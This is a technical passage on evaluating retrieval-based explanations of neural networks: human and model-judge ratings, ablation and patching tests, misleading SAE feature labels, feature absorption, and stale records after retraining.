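The raters gave the same rating 32% of the time, about as often as if they had ignored the answers and picked 3, 4 or 5 at random. Two raters picking that way would agree exactly 33% of the time and be within one point of each other 78% of the time, and their average rating would be 4.0.

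Differences in expertise also explain too little of the disagreement between raters. For the face network, 46% of pairs of ratings differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 1.3. With three raters at each level of expertise, the gaps between the groups' averages would account for about 0.1 of this, or 7%, compared with about 12% for the classifier. Raters may differ in strictness for other reasons, which the researchers could test by subtracting each rater's average and recalculating the agreement.

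Differences in how strictly raters score don't affect Kendall's W, because it compares only their rankings of the seven qualities. It runs from 0 to 1, and nine raters who rank at random score 0.11 on average. W was 0.260 for the face network, which suggests some agreement, and 0.083 for the classifier, which is below the chance average.

The raters may have agreed so little because the answers were all about equally good, or because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The study can't show which. Planting errors in some answers, such as a wrong correlation or an invented mechanism, would have settled it. The faithfulness question was also hard to answer, because it asked whether an explanation accurately reflects the network's behaviour, and even an expert can't know what dimension 63 does without testing it.

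Model judges don't solve this problem. Claude Opus scored the conversations 0.59 and 0.47 points higher than people did. It rated the faithfulness of the face-network conversations 4.74 out of 5, although about a third of Qwen3-8B's claims on a separate set of questions lacked support. GPT-5.1's scores were only 0.24 and 0.22 points higher than people's, and it rated faithfulness and correctness slightly lower than people did.

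The same tendency appeared in a very different field in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), where five model judges scored assessments of merchants' risk 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment experts did. If the excess is constant, it doesn't affect comparisons between two versions of a system, but it can affect whether a system reaches a pass mark.

In the classifier's scores, Claude Opus ranked trustworthiness second of the seven qualities, while people ranked it sixth. This contradicts Chouman and colleagues' claim that people and model judges put the qualities in the same order. Model judges are probably more useful for comparing single claims with the records than for grading whole conversations.

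### Sufficiency and necessity

An answer that the records fully support can still name the wrong units as causes. Units are sufficient for a behaviour if setting them to suitable values produces it, and necessary if disrupting them stops it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* how to test both by copying activations from one run of a network into another. Copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests sufficiency, and copying in the other direction tests necessity.

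A unit can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only when both a fur filter and a snout filter are active. Both filters are necessary, because silencing either one stops the recognition, but activating one alone isn't enough. If the classifier instead needs only one of the two filters, activating either is sufficient, and neither is necessary because the classifier can still recognise the dog using the other.

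Language models contain backup components. When researchers ablate one of the name-mover heads in GPT-2, another head takes over part of its function. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the head's original contribution. Barez and colleagues add that it is often hard to establish that a component is strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. In practice, researchers measure the size of an effect and compare it with a control.

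### Amplifying and ablating filters

Chouman and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the image classifier. To test sufficiency, they took each of the 90 possible changes from one class to another, such as cat to dog, and retrieved eight filters for the target class. They multiplied these filters' outputs by 30, 50 or 70 in separate trials, which gave 270 trials in total. A trial counted as a success if the classifier switched to the target class and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. The second condition excludes pictures already close to a tie.

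For necessity, they took pictures that the classifier had recognised correctly and set the eight filters for the right class to zero.

| How the eight filters were chosen | Switched to the target when amplified | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with the primary-class rule | 76.3% | 38.3 points |
| Ranking by selectivity alone | 58.9% | Not reported |
| At random | 6.7% | 3.6 points |

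The ablation result is good evidence that the retrieved filters matter. Ablating them had a larger effect than ablating random filters, and the average difference grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 34.7 with eight, so the classifier relies on many filters. The effect was larger than for random filters in every class, but for deer the difference was only 4.7 points. The classifier also has fewer filters selective for deer, 24 compared with 29–57 for the other classes.

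The filters weren't strictly necessary, because the classifier still recognised 61.7% of the pictures without them. The researchers also measured accuracy only on the class whose filters they ablated. If ablating the dog filters reduced accuracy on ships just as much, the filters would be important in general rather than specific to dogs.

The paper's text gives 100 pictures per class for this test, but a caption gives 1,000 per class. The caption's figure is probably the total, because the test collection has only 1,000 pictures per class and the classifier gets 84.66% of them right.

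The control for amplification is weaker than it looks. Amplifying random filters produced the target class only 6.7% of the time, but it may often have changed the prediction to a class other than the target. Even if it always switched the prediction to one of the nine other classes at random, it would produce the target only 11% of the time. Reporting how often the prediction changed at all would show how disruptive the amplification was.

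After this test, the researchers kept adjusting the settings for the pairs that had failed, trying different pictures and amplification of up to 1,000-fold, and eventually succeeded on 88 of 90. They report no such search for random filters, and they rightly keep 76.3% as the main result.

### The primary-class rule

The gap between 58.9% and 76.3% comes from a simple condition. For a target class c, the system uses only filters whose strongest class is c:

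F(c) = {f : s(f, c) is the highest of filter f's ten class scores}.

Filter 81 scores 0.92 for dog and 0.31 for cat. When a user asks for a cat, ranking filters by cat score may place filter 81 above one that scores 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for dog (invented figures). If a filter's influence on each class is roughly proportional to its scores, amplifying filter 81 adds about three times as much support for dog as for cat. The rule excludes filter 81 and keeps the weaker filter, which favours cats.

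Adding the rule raised successes from 159 (58.9%) to 206 (76.3%) out of 270. Ranking by raw activations also scored 58.9%, so the stored scores were as useful as the original measurements, and the improvement came from the rule. Chouman and colleagues argue that only structured records make such a rule possible. The rule could use any table with one score per filter and class, but not a sentence such as "responds to dogs and cats".

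The rule doesn't depend on how close the second-highest score is. A filter that scores 0.50 for dog and 0.49 for cat counts as a dog filter, although amplifying it may do little to separate the two classes. A builder could instead rank filters by the target's score minus the highest other score, and test this ranking against the rule on the same pictures. Similar classes may remain difficult with either method. The last filter layer's average responses to cats and dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the two changes that never succeeded, airplane to automobile and ship to truck, were both between vehicles.

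The rule still selects filters by what activates them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer language models. The rule should therefore narrow the candidates for an intervention test rather than replace the test.

### What 30-fold amplification leaves open

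Multiplying a filter's output by 30 to 70 takes it far outside the range that real pictures produce. Filter 0 in the first layer has an average activation of 0.128 and a recorded maximum of 0.31. Thirty times the average is 3.84, more than 12 times the maximum.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, question experiments that multiply features by a factor of up to 15. They show that an unnatural activation can switch on pathways that normal inputs never use. The output may then change as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. The distortion can also be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation.

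The amplification test shows that the retrieved filters can push the classifier towards a class, but it doesn't show that they do so on ordinary pictures. At 10-fold amplification, the success rate fell to 44%. This objection applies less to the ablation test, because zero is a normal value for many filters, though not for those that are always somewhat active.

A better test of sufficiency would insert values that the network actually produces. Chouman and colleagues take their standard of causal faithfulness from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sets parts of a model to the values they would have on another input. For the classifier, this would mean recording the values of the eight dog filters on a picture of a dog and inserting them while the network processes a picture of a cat.

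Values that each occur naturally can still form an unnatural combination. Suppose the natural activations of two filters fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing eventually produces a point outside the natural range, for a range of nearly any shape.

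Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, because this also reveals effects too small to change the prediction. The same increase of 2 in a raw score can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Both raw scores need checking, since damage that only lowers the wrong answer's score also widens the difference.

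For the face network, the causal evidence consists of 17 human ratings. The edited faces scored 2.12 out of 5 for matching the request, and 94% kept the person's identity. Chouman and colleagues blame the network's poor image quality for the low score, but they did not compare these edits with edits to randomly chosen dimensions, so retrieval could also have picked the wrong dimensions. They note that every request for a smile retrieved the same five dimensions, which shows only that retrieval is consistent.

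### A null result on GPT-2

On GPT-2, the researchers tested heads for the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. They used path patching, which copies activations between two runs along chosen connections, on 80 pairs of normal and altered prompts. The outcome is the share of the normal effect that the chosen heads restore. Mueller and colleagues define a similar share for a set of components C:

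f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the difference between the scores of two competing answers, N is the complete network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The value is 0 if C recovers none of the effect and 1 if it recovers all of it.

| Heads patched | Retrieved heads | Random heads | Seven known heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.037 | about 0.05 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 0.088 | about 0.11 | – |
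| 20 | 0.182 | about 0.16 | – |
| 30 | 0.409 | 0.233 | – |

When each set had seven heads, the retrieved heads restored less than a third as much as the known heads and slightly less than random heads. With 30 heads, the retrieved set did better than random, but 30 is a fifth of all the heads in the model. Chouman and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of precision. They also tested the heads retrieved using each of the six fields alone, and none of these sets had a significantly larger effect than random heads after correction for the number of tests.

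Their main explanation is that GPT-2 spreads this task over many heads, so even the seven known ones restore only 11.7%. They add that the records describe where heads attend, which is related to, but not the same as, the heads' causal effect. The second reason is more convincing, because the first doesn't explain why the known heads did three times as well as the retrieved ones.

The result with 30 heads needs a stricter control, because the search could have beaten random heads just by favouring the right layers. Patching all the heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 restored 16.9%, 22.3% and 29.4% respectively, which sums to 68.6% for 36 heads. If the effects are additive, which they may not be, 30 random heads from these layers would restore about 57%, more than the 40.9% restored by the retrieved heads.

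The random baseline is also uncertain. In the layer test, random sets of matching size restored between −0.3% and 1.6%, but judging by the table, 12 random heads should restore between 5% and 11%. The paper also describes the layer test as inserting activations from the altered prompt into the model. This would normally break the behaviour, yet the paper reports a share restored, so it is unclear whether the test measures necessity or sufficiency.

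Simpler tests on GPT-2 gave better results. Replacing three retrieved heads with their average outputs disrupted copying of repeated text 2.0 to 3.1 times as much as replacing three random heads. For two other behaviours, the ratios were 4.1 and 4.5. The researchers chose the number of heads for each behaviour using the same data, which may favour the retrieved heads. Still, the null result applies to one demanding task, so it doesn't show that the records are useless for finding causes in language models.

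Even a sound intervention test can rank two sets of units in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, which are sets of connected components that are supposed to carry out a task. They scored each circuit by replacing everything outside it, then measured how often it gave the full model's answers on new prompts. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs from four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score matched the full model less often on the new prompts.

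How often the score ranked circuits wrongly depended heavily on the replacement values. On a task about comparing years, it ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Zeros weren't always the worst choice, so a builder comparing retrieval methods should use at least two kinds of replacement and ignore small differences.

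### A checklist in order of cost

The first three checks are enough for an answer that only restates the records. An answer about causes also needs the interventions. The interventions take little time on a small classifier, but on a large language model they can cost more than the human ratings at the end of the list.

1. **Match the figures.** Have software compare every quoted value with the record, together with its unit and field.
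2. **Check the choice of units.** If the user wants to change the output, confirm that the target is each unit's strongest concept, and mention any strong competitors in the answer.
3. **Check each claim.** Use a checker that agrees with hand-labelled claims from the same system. Remove unsupported claims about the network or mark them as interpretation.
4. **Ablate the units.** Use new inputs and compare the effect with that of equally active units from the same layers. Measure other behaviours too, to see whether the effect is specific.
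5. **Insert real values.** Copy activations from an input that shows the behaviour. If amplification is necessary, start small and report where it leaves the natural range.
6. **Repeat the interventions.** Try a second kind of replacement value and another set of inputs before concluding that one set of units is better than another.
7. **Ask people.** Mix in answers with planted errors and report how many the raters catch, alongside their average scores.

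## Recognising labels that mislead

An answer can match the stored records exactly and still mislead, because the records can be misleading. A user can spot some bad labels from the numbers stored next to them. Others have excellent scores, and the user can detect them only by running new text through the network.

### A weak association worded as an identity

According to its record, dimension 63 of the face network "primarily encodes" wearing lipstick, with a correlation of 0.303. Lipstick therefore accounts for about 9% of the dimension's variance (the square of the correlation). If half the faces wear lipstick and the values follow bell curves, a random face with lipstick has a higher value on this dimension than a random face without it about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for an unrelated dimension.

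The strong wording comes from Chouman and colleagues' template, which names whichever of the 40 attributes has the strongest correlation with the dimension, however weak. With 1,000 images, the largest of 40 accidental correlations would be about 0.08, so even a dimension unrelated to all the attributes would get a record of what it "primarily encodes". Lipstick's correlation is well above that level, but lipstick still accounts for only a small part of the variation in dimension 63.

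Another document about the same dimension goes further and states that it "primarily controls" lipstick when the network generates a face. This claim is based on the same correlation, which can't show control. The dimension also correlates strongly with 368 of the other 511 dimensions (72%), so it may reflect something broad, such as lighting or hair, for which lipstick is the closest word in the vocabulary.

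A user can spot this problem from a confident verb next to a low number, or from a long list of near-duplicates. The remedy is to use a verb that fits the number. A better sentence would be: "Of 40 attributes, lipstick correlates most with this dimension (0.303, about 9% of the variance); the dimension's effect on faces was not tested." The classifier's records already contain one sentence of this kind, which describes filter 0 as a general-purpose detector because its selectivity is only 0.16.

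Any cut-off between "weakly associated" and "encodes" is arbitrary, and even a higher correlation wouldn't show that a dimension controls what it correlates with. Hiding weak records completely would be a mistake, because the 35 dimensions in the lipstick family might have a clear effect when combined.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

Labels that fit only a unit's strongest activations are harder to spot, because they can score well. The 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. On average, 64% of the texts that fitted a description activated its neuron, and 50% of the texts that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate in a sentence about Thursday but did in one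 about Philadelphia.

The high scores were possible because each came from only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, at least one of the five random excerpts will contain it about 0.5% of the time, and the wrong label will get a perfect score in nearly all other cases.

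Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and the new measure of accuracy was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the score than it appears, because all 300 neurons had high scores, which left little variation to correlate. The causal results were worse for the descriptions, because on most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as changing random ones. Changing neurons chosen by their activation on the relevant words had far more effect.

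Those were raw neurons with descriptions from an early method. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a milder form of the problem in SAE features. Sensitivity is the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to the ones that are known to activate it. They measured it without using a description:

1. Collect 15 excerpts that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest.
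2. Have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

One test used features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with ten new texts per feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on five or fewer of their texts, and 23 of those activated on two or fewer. Some of the 82 could be bad luck, because a feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Such a feature would almost never activate on two or fewer, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the 23.

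The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that had activated it. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of other real excerpts.

Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "harmful requests" with a sensitivity of 0.5. The feature will fail to activate on about half of the requests that resemble its own examples, so if it doesn't activate on a conversation, that is weak evidence that the conversation is harmless. The problem is worse in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million.

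Tian and colleagues also tried adding the feature's description to the instructions for writing new texts. The resulting texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. This is another reason to store the excerpts with the description.

Vague wording is another sign that a label may mislead. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify where the category ends. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A user can write a few texts on each side of the unclear boundary and run them through the model to see which ones activate the neuron.

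A sensitivity test is practical for any feature that someone is about to rely on, but it can't reveal a second, unrelated meaning, because the new texts are modelled on known examples. Finding a second meaning requires texts that the label excludes or several descriptions per unit. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which removed 79% of their sample from the largest SAE. They therefore don't know how sensitive most of that SAE's features are.

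### Scores that a random network can match

Keeping only labels with high scores may not avoid these problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

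For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even though the random versions can't have learned anything about language. In a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

One possible explanation is that a random network still starts from the same vector each time it processes the word "return", so an SAE can find a feature for that word. The label "the word 'return'" is then accurate, and its high score is justified. Because a label can be accurate even for a unit that reflects only the input text, a high score is not evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

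One sign of such a unit is that its examples all contain the same word. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ q(t) log q(t),

where q(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if all the activation is on one token, and it is higher the more tokens share it. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In the random copies, it tended to stay low.

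A trained model can make good use of features that detect single words, so low entropy isn't a fault in itself. The overlap also depends on model size, and random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at their random starting points, while in another they could move as long as their cosine similarity to those starting points was at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

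The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. That leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test. Even so, a difference of 0.03 in average score is too small to show that the trained features are the ones the model uses.

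A builder can also run the whole labelling process on a random copy of the model and report the average score for both. This requires training at least one more SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single A100 processor. The comparison indicates how much of the average score comes from the text alone, but not which labels in the store are uninformative.

### When the test is at fault

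A low score doesn't prove that a label is bad either. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher labelled each of 40 random SAE features from Gemma 3 27B in two ways. One label came from the feature's five strongest examples. The other came from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's state on the strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, and both sets scored about the same, close to chance.

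The test texts included each feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest examples. For one feature, the three strongest examples were about earning money on Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs, and the first label mentioned this. The fourth seemed to come from a honey seller's help page, the seventh from software release notes, and the eighth from an article about an Indian bandit. If the feature responds to something all these examples share, neither label captured it and the low score was accurate.

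However, the features come from a late layer, so some may mainly affect the next word, which these tests don't measure. The scorer may also have misapplied good labels, as seems to have happened to the experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. Including some features with well-established labels would have helped to show whether the labels or the test was at fault, since the test would be broken if those features also scored near chance. Without such features, the equal scores are not evidence that the two methods are equally good.

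Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the formulas used to score labels. They reasoned that a score should fall when a correct label is made much too narrow or much too broad. To simulate these errors, they randomly removed half of the examples marked as fitting the label, or added wrong ones, and recalculated the score. Only five of 18 measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1, and intersection over union (IoU).

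A hypothetical unit shows how the others fail. It activates equally strongly on exactly 100 of 100,000 texts. The narrow label fits only 50 of those texts, while the broad one fits all 100 plus another 100 on which the unit does not activate.

| Measure | Right label | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of fitting texts that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall: share of activating texts that fit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
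| AUC: chance that a fitting text activates the unit more than another text does, with ties counting half | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| IoU: texts that fit and activate, divided by texts that do either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AUC hardly changes for the narrow label, because the 50 texts it leaves out are far outnumbered by the 99,900 silent ones. PRISM's score and two of FADE's use the probability that AUC measures, so a store that relies on them should add a measure such as IoU or F1. People who look at a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits are measuring only recall, which can't detect a label that is too broad.

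A good measure can become unreliable because of how the texts are sampled. Correlation passed the checks when calculated on all the texts but failed when calculated on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones, which is how OpenAI scored the GPT-2 neurons. Testing on a representative sample takes more work, and for rare features the sample has to be very large. Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum, so a measure that passes may still be unreliable in other ways.

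### One label for a hundred features

Even a true label with a fair score may not distinguish its unit from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other.

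McCann gives an average of 3.07 features per label, but this understates how many features share the label of a randomly chosen feature, because such a feature is more likely to come from a large group. The sizes of the 15 largest groups imply that a randomly chosen feature belongs, on average, to a group of at least 20 with the same label.

Even a high detection score can't distinguish two features that have the same label and activate on the same texts, because both get the same score. The experts' notes record differences that the short label "plural nouns" left out. Some features with that label activated mainly in algebra or scientific text, and others predicted words like "are".

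Many of the 722 features concern grammatical number, so labels in a more varied sample might repeat less often. Filtering by layer also helps, but the 101 features come from 18 places in the two models, which leaves five or six per place on average.

Several nearly identical descriptions on a results page are a sign that the labels may mislead. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. For a feature f and a similar feature g, each test pair contains one text that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. Given f's label, a judge model rates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher rating, so a label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this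 takes about 32 times as much computation as one detection score.

This is a good test for the top few results of a search, but running it on a whole store takes a lot of compute. It doesn't work if f activates on every text that activates g, because no texts activate only g. It also can't help with two features that behave identically, because any accurate label fits both.

McCann also suggests, as an alternative, dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which needs almost no extra computation. The adjusted score is too crude to use alone. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01 even though the label is true, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural".

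### Concepts that only seem to be missing

A network may represent a concept even when a search finds no unit for it. SAE features are not the network's natural parts, with one feature per concept. SAE training rewards features that rebuild activations with little total activity, and this can favour combinations that no person would choose.

Suppose a model has a direction s for words that start with S and a direction w for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the activation contains s + w. An SAE with a feature for each direction would activate both at strength 1, and training would penalise the total strength of 2. A single feature along s + w reconstructs the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

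Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short", where feature 1085 activates instead. Ablating feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The ablation had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction. Feature 1085 therefore carries the first-letter information, even though its examples suggest only the label "short".

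They call this absorption, and they found it in every SAE they tested for language models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the size and sparsity of the SAE. The review cautions that the formal argument covers only a narrow family of solutions and so doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb features. It also describes the opposite problem, hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges concepts that often occur together.

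The list of concepts also changes with the size of the SAE. In feature splitting, a feature for mathematics in a small SAE becomes separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so they carried information it had missed entirely, rather than more detailed versions of concepts it already had.

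A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first SAE's features, split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A search for "scientist" could miss the Einstein feature, even though that feature may carry the model's information that Einstein was a scientist.

Making an SAE larger doesn't produce a final list of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that, without a limit on size, one of the best solutions under the standard objective has a separate feature for every data point. SAEs can also easily miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, most of them rarely active. Three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most frequently active ones, while accounting for 71% of the variance.

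Some features may have no concept that fits in a short label. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether the words a feature promotes form a coherent group. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails can still respond to a clear topic. A feature may also matter mainly because it changes where later attention heads attend. An explainer that must always write a label will still describe such a feature's example texts.

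If a search finds nothing, the user can run a few clear examples of the concept through the model and see which features activate. If a general feature is inactive and a more specific one is active, absorption is likely. The user can then train a simple classifier on the model's raw activations, which needs labelled examples but no SAE. On the first-letter task, no SAE's best single feature did as well as such a classifier. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, although the model may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

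The answer to the user should be equally limited. The store can support the claim that "this SAE has no labelled feature for sarcasm", but not the claim that "the model has no concept of sarcasm".

### How a search makes bad labels worse

A search returns the units whose labels match the query, including any that match by mistake, so wrong labels can be much more common in the results than in the whole store. Suppose a store has 100,000 units, of which 20 respond to sarcasm, and 16 of these have the right label. If one in 1,000 of the other units is wrongly labelled as responding to sarcasm, the search returns 16 right units and about 100 wrong ones. Only about 14% of the results are right, although almost all the labels in the store are accurate about sarcasm.

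Semantic search also returns its nearest match even when nothing fits. Setting a minimum similarity helps, but the right minimum depends on the number of records in the store. Suppose the similarities between a query and unrelated records follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 (invented figures). The highest similarity among 224 unrelated records would typically be about 0.32, and among 50 million about 0.55. A minimum of 0.40 would usually reject all the unrelated records in the small store but let through more than 4,000 in the large one.

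A minimum similarity also won't remove records that match closely in wording alone, such as the prepared question about dimension 64 that came up in the search for dimension 63. Queries for invented or absent concepts can help set the minimum. If a real query's best result is no more similar than the best results for those queries, the system should report no match.

The language model that writes the answer then leaves out the remaining warning signs. A record may contain a correlation of 0.303, a detection score of 0.6 and a note that nobody has tested the unit's effect. The language model may shorten all of this to "Dimension 63 controls lipstick" because that reads better. If the search returns five weakly related dimensions, the language model can turn them into a confident account of how the network represents make-up.

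Users should be suspicious of any answer that names a unit without a strength, a score or an example. Builders can have the software add these next to the unit's name, so the language model can't leave them out. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence behind a description as weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if it also predicts which new texts will activate the unit and which won't, and stronger if it also survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Showing this grade next to each label would help, though many users will still read only the label.

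### Records of units that no longer exist

An accurate label can become wrong when the unit it describes changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. After such a retraining, about 92,000 of the original 131,000 descriptions would describe features that the new SAE doesn't contain.

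The matching features would also have new numbers. If the store still holds the old record for feature 4127, exact match will retrieve the label "guide dogs" for whatever feature now has that number. Every figure in the answer will match the record, so checks of response faithfulness can't catch the error.

Paulo and Belrose retrained only the SAE, so their figure doesn't measure how many descriptions stay accurate when someone fine-tunes the language model and keeps the old SAE. In that case the feature numbers stay the same, which makes the change harder to notice.

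A record may be out of date if its model or SAE version differs from the one in use, or if it lists no version. A more direct test is to run the record's stored examples through the current network. If the unit no longer activates on them, the record is out of date. Software can test a few hundred random records this way after every update and block the whole store if many fail. A record that passes may still be wrong, because the unit may still respond to its strongest examples but respond differently to other inputs.

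To reuse descriptions after retraining, a builder has to match the old and new features by direction or by their activations on the same texts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a feature similar to a given one will appear in another training run. The features likely to reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Those unlikely to reappear each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings.

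This helps decide which records to renew first. Losing 70% of the features may remove much less than 70% of what a user needs, if most of the lost ones are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can cover the same small group of directions in each run but divide it up differently. A description of the whole group could therefore remain valid even when the labels of individual features don't. But stability doesn't show that a label is right, because a feature that reappears in every run can get the same wrong description each time.
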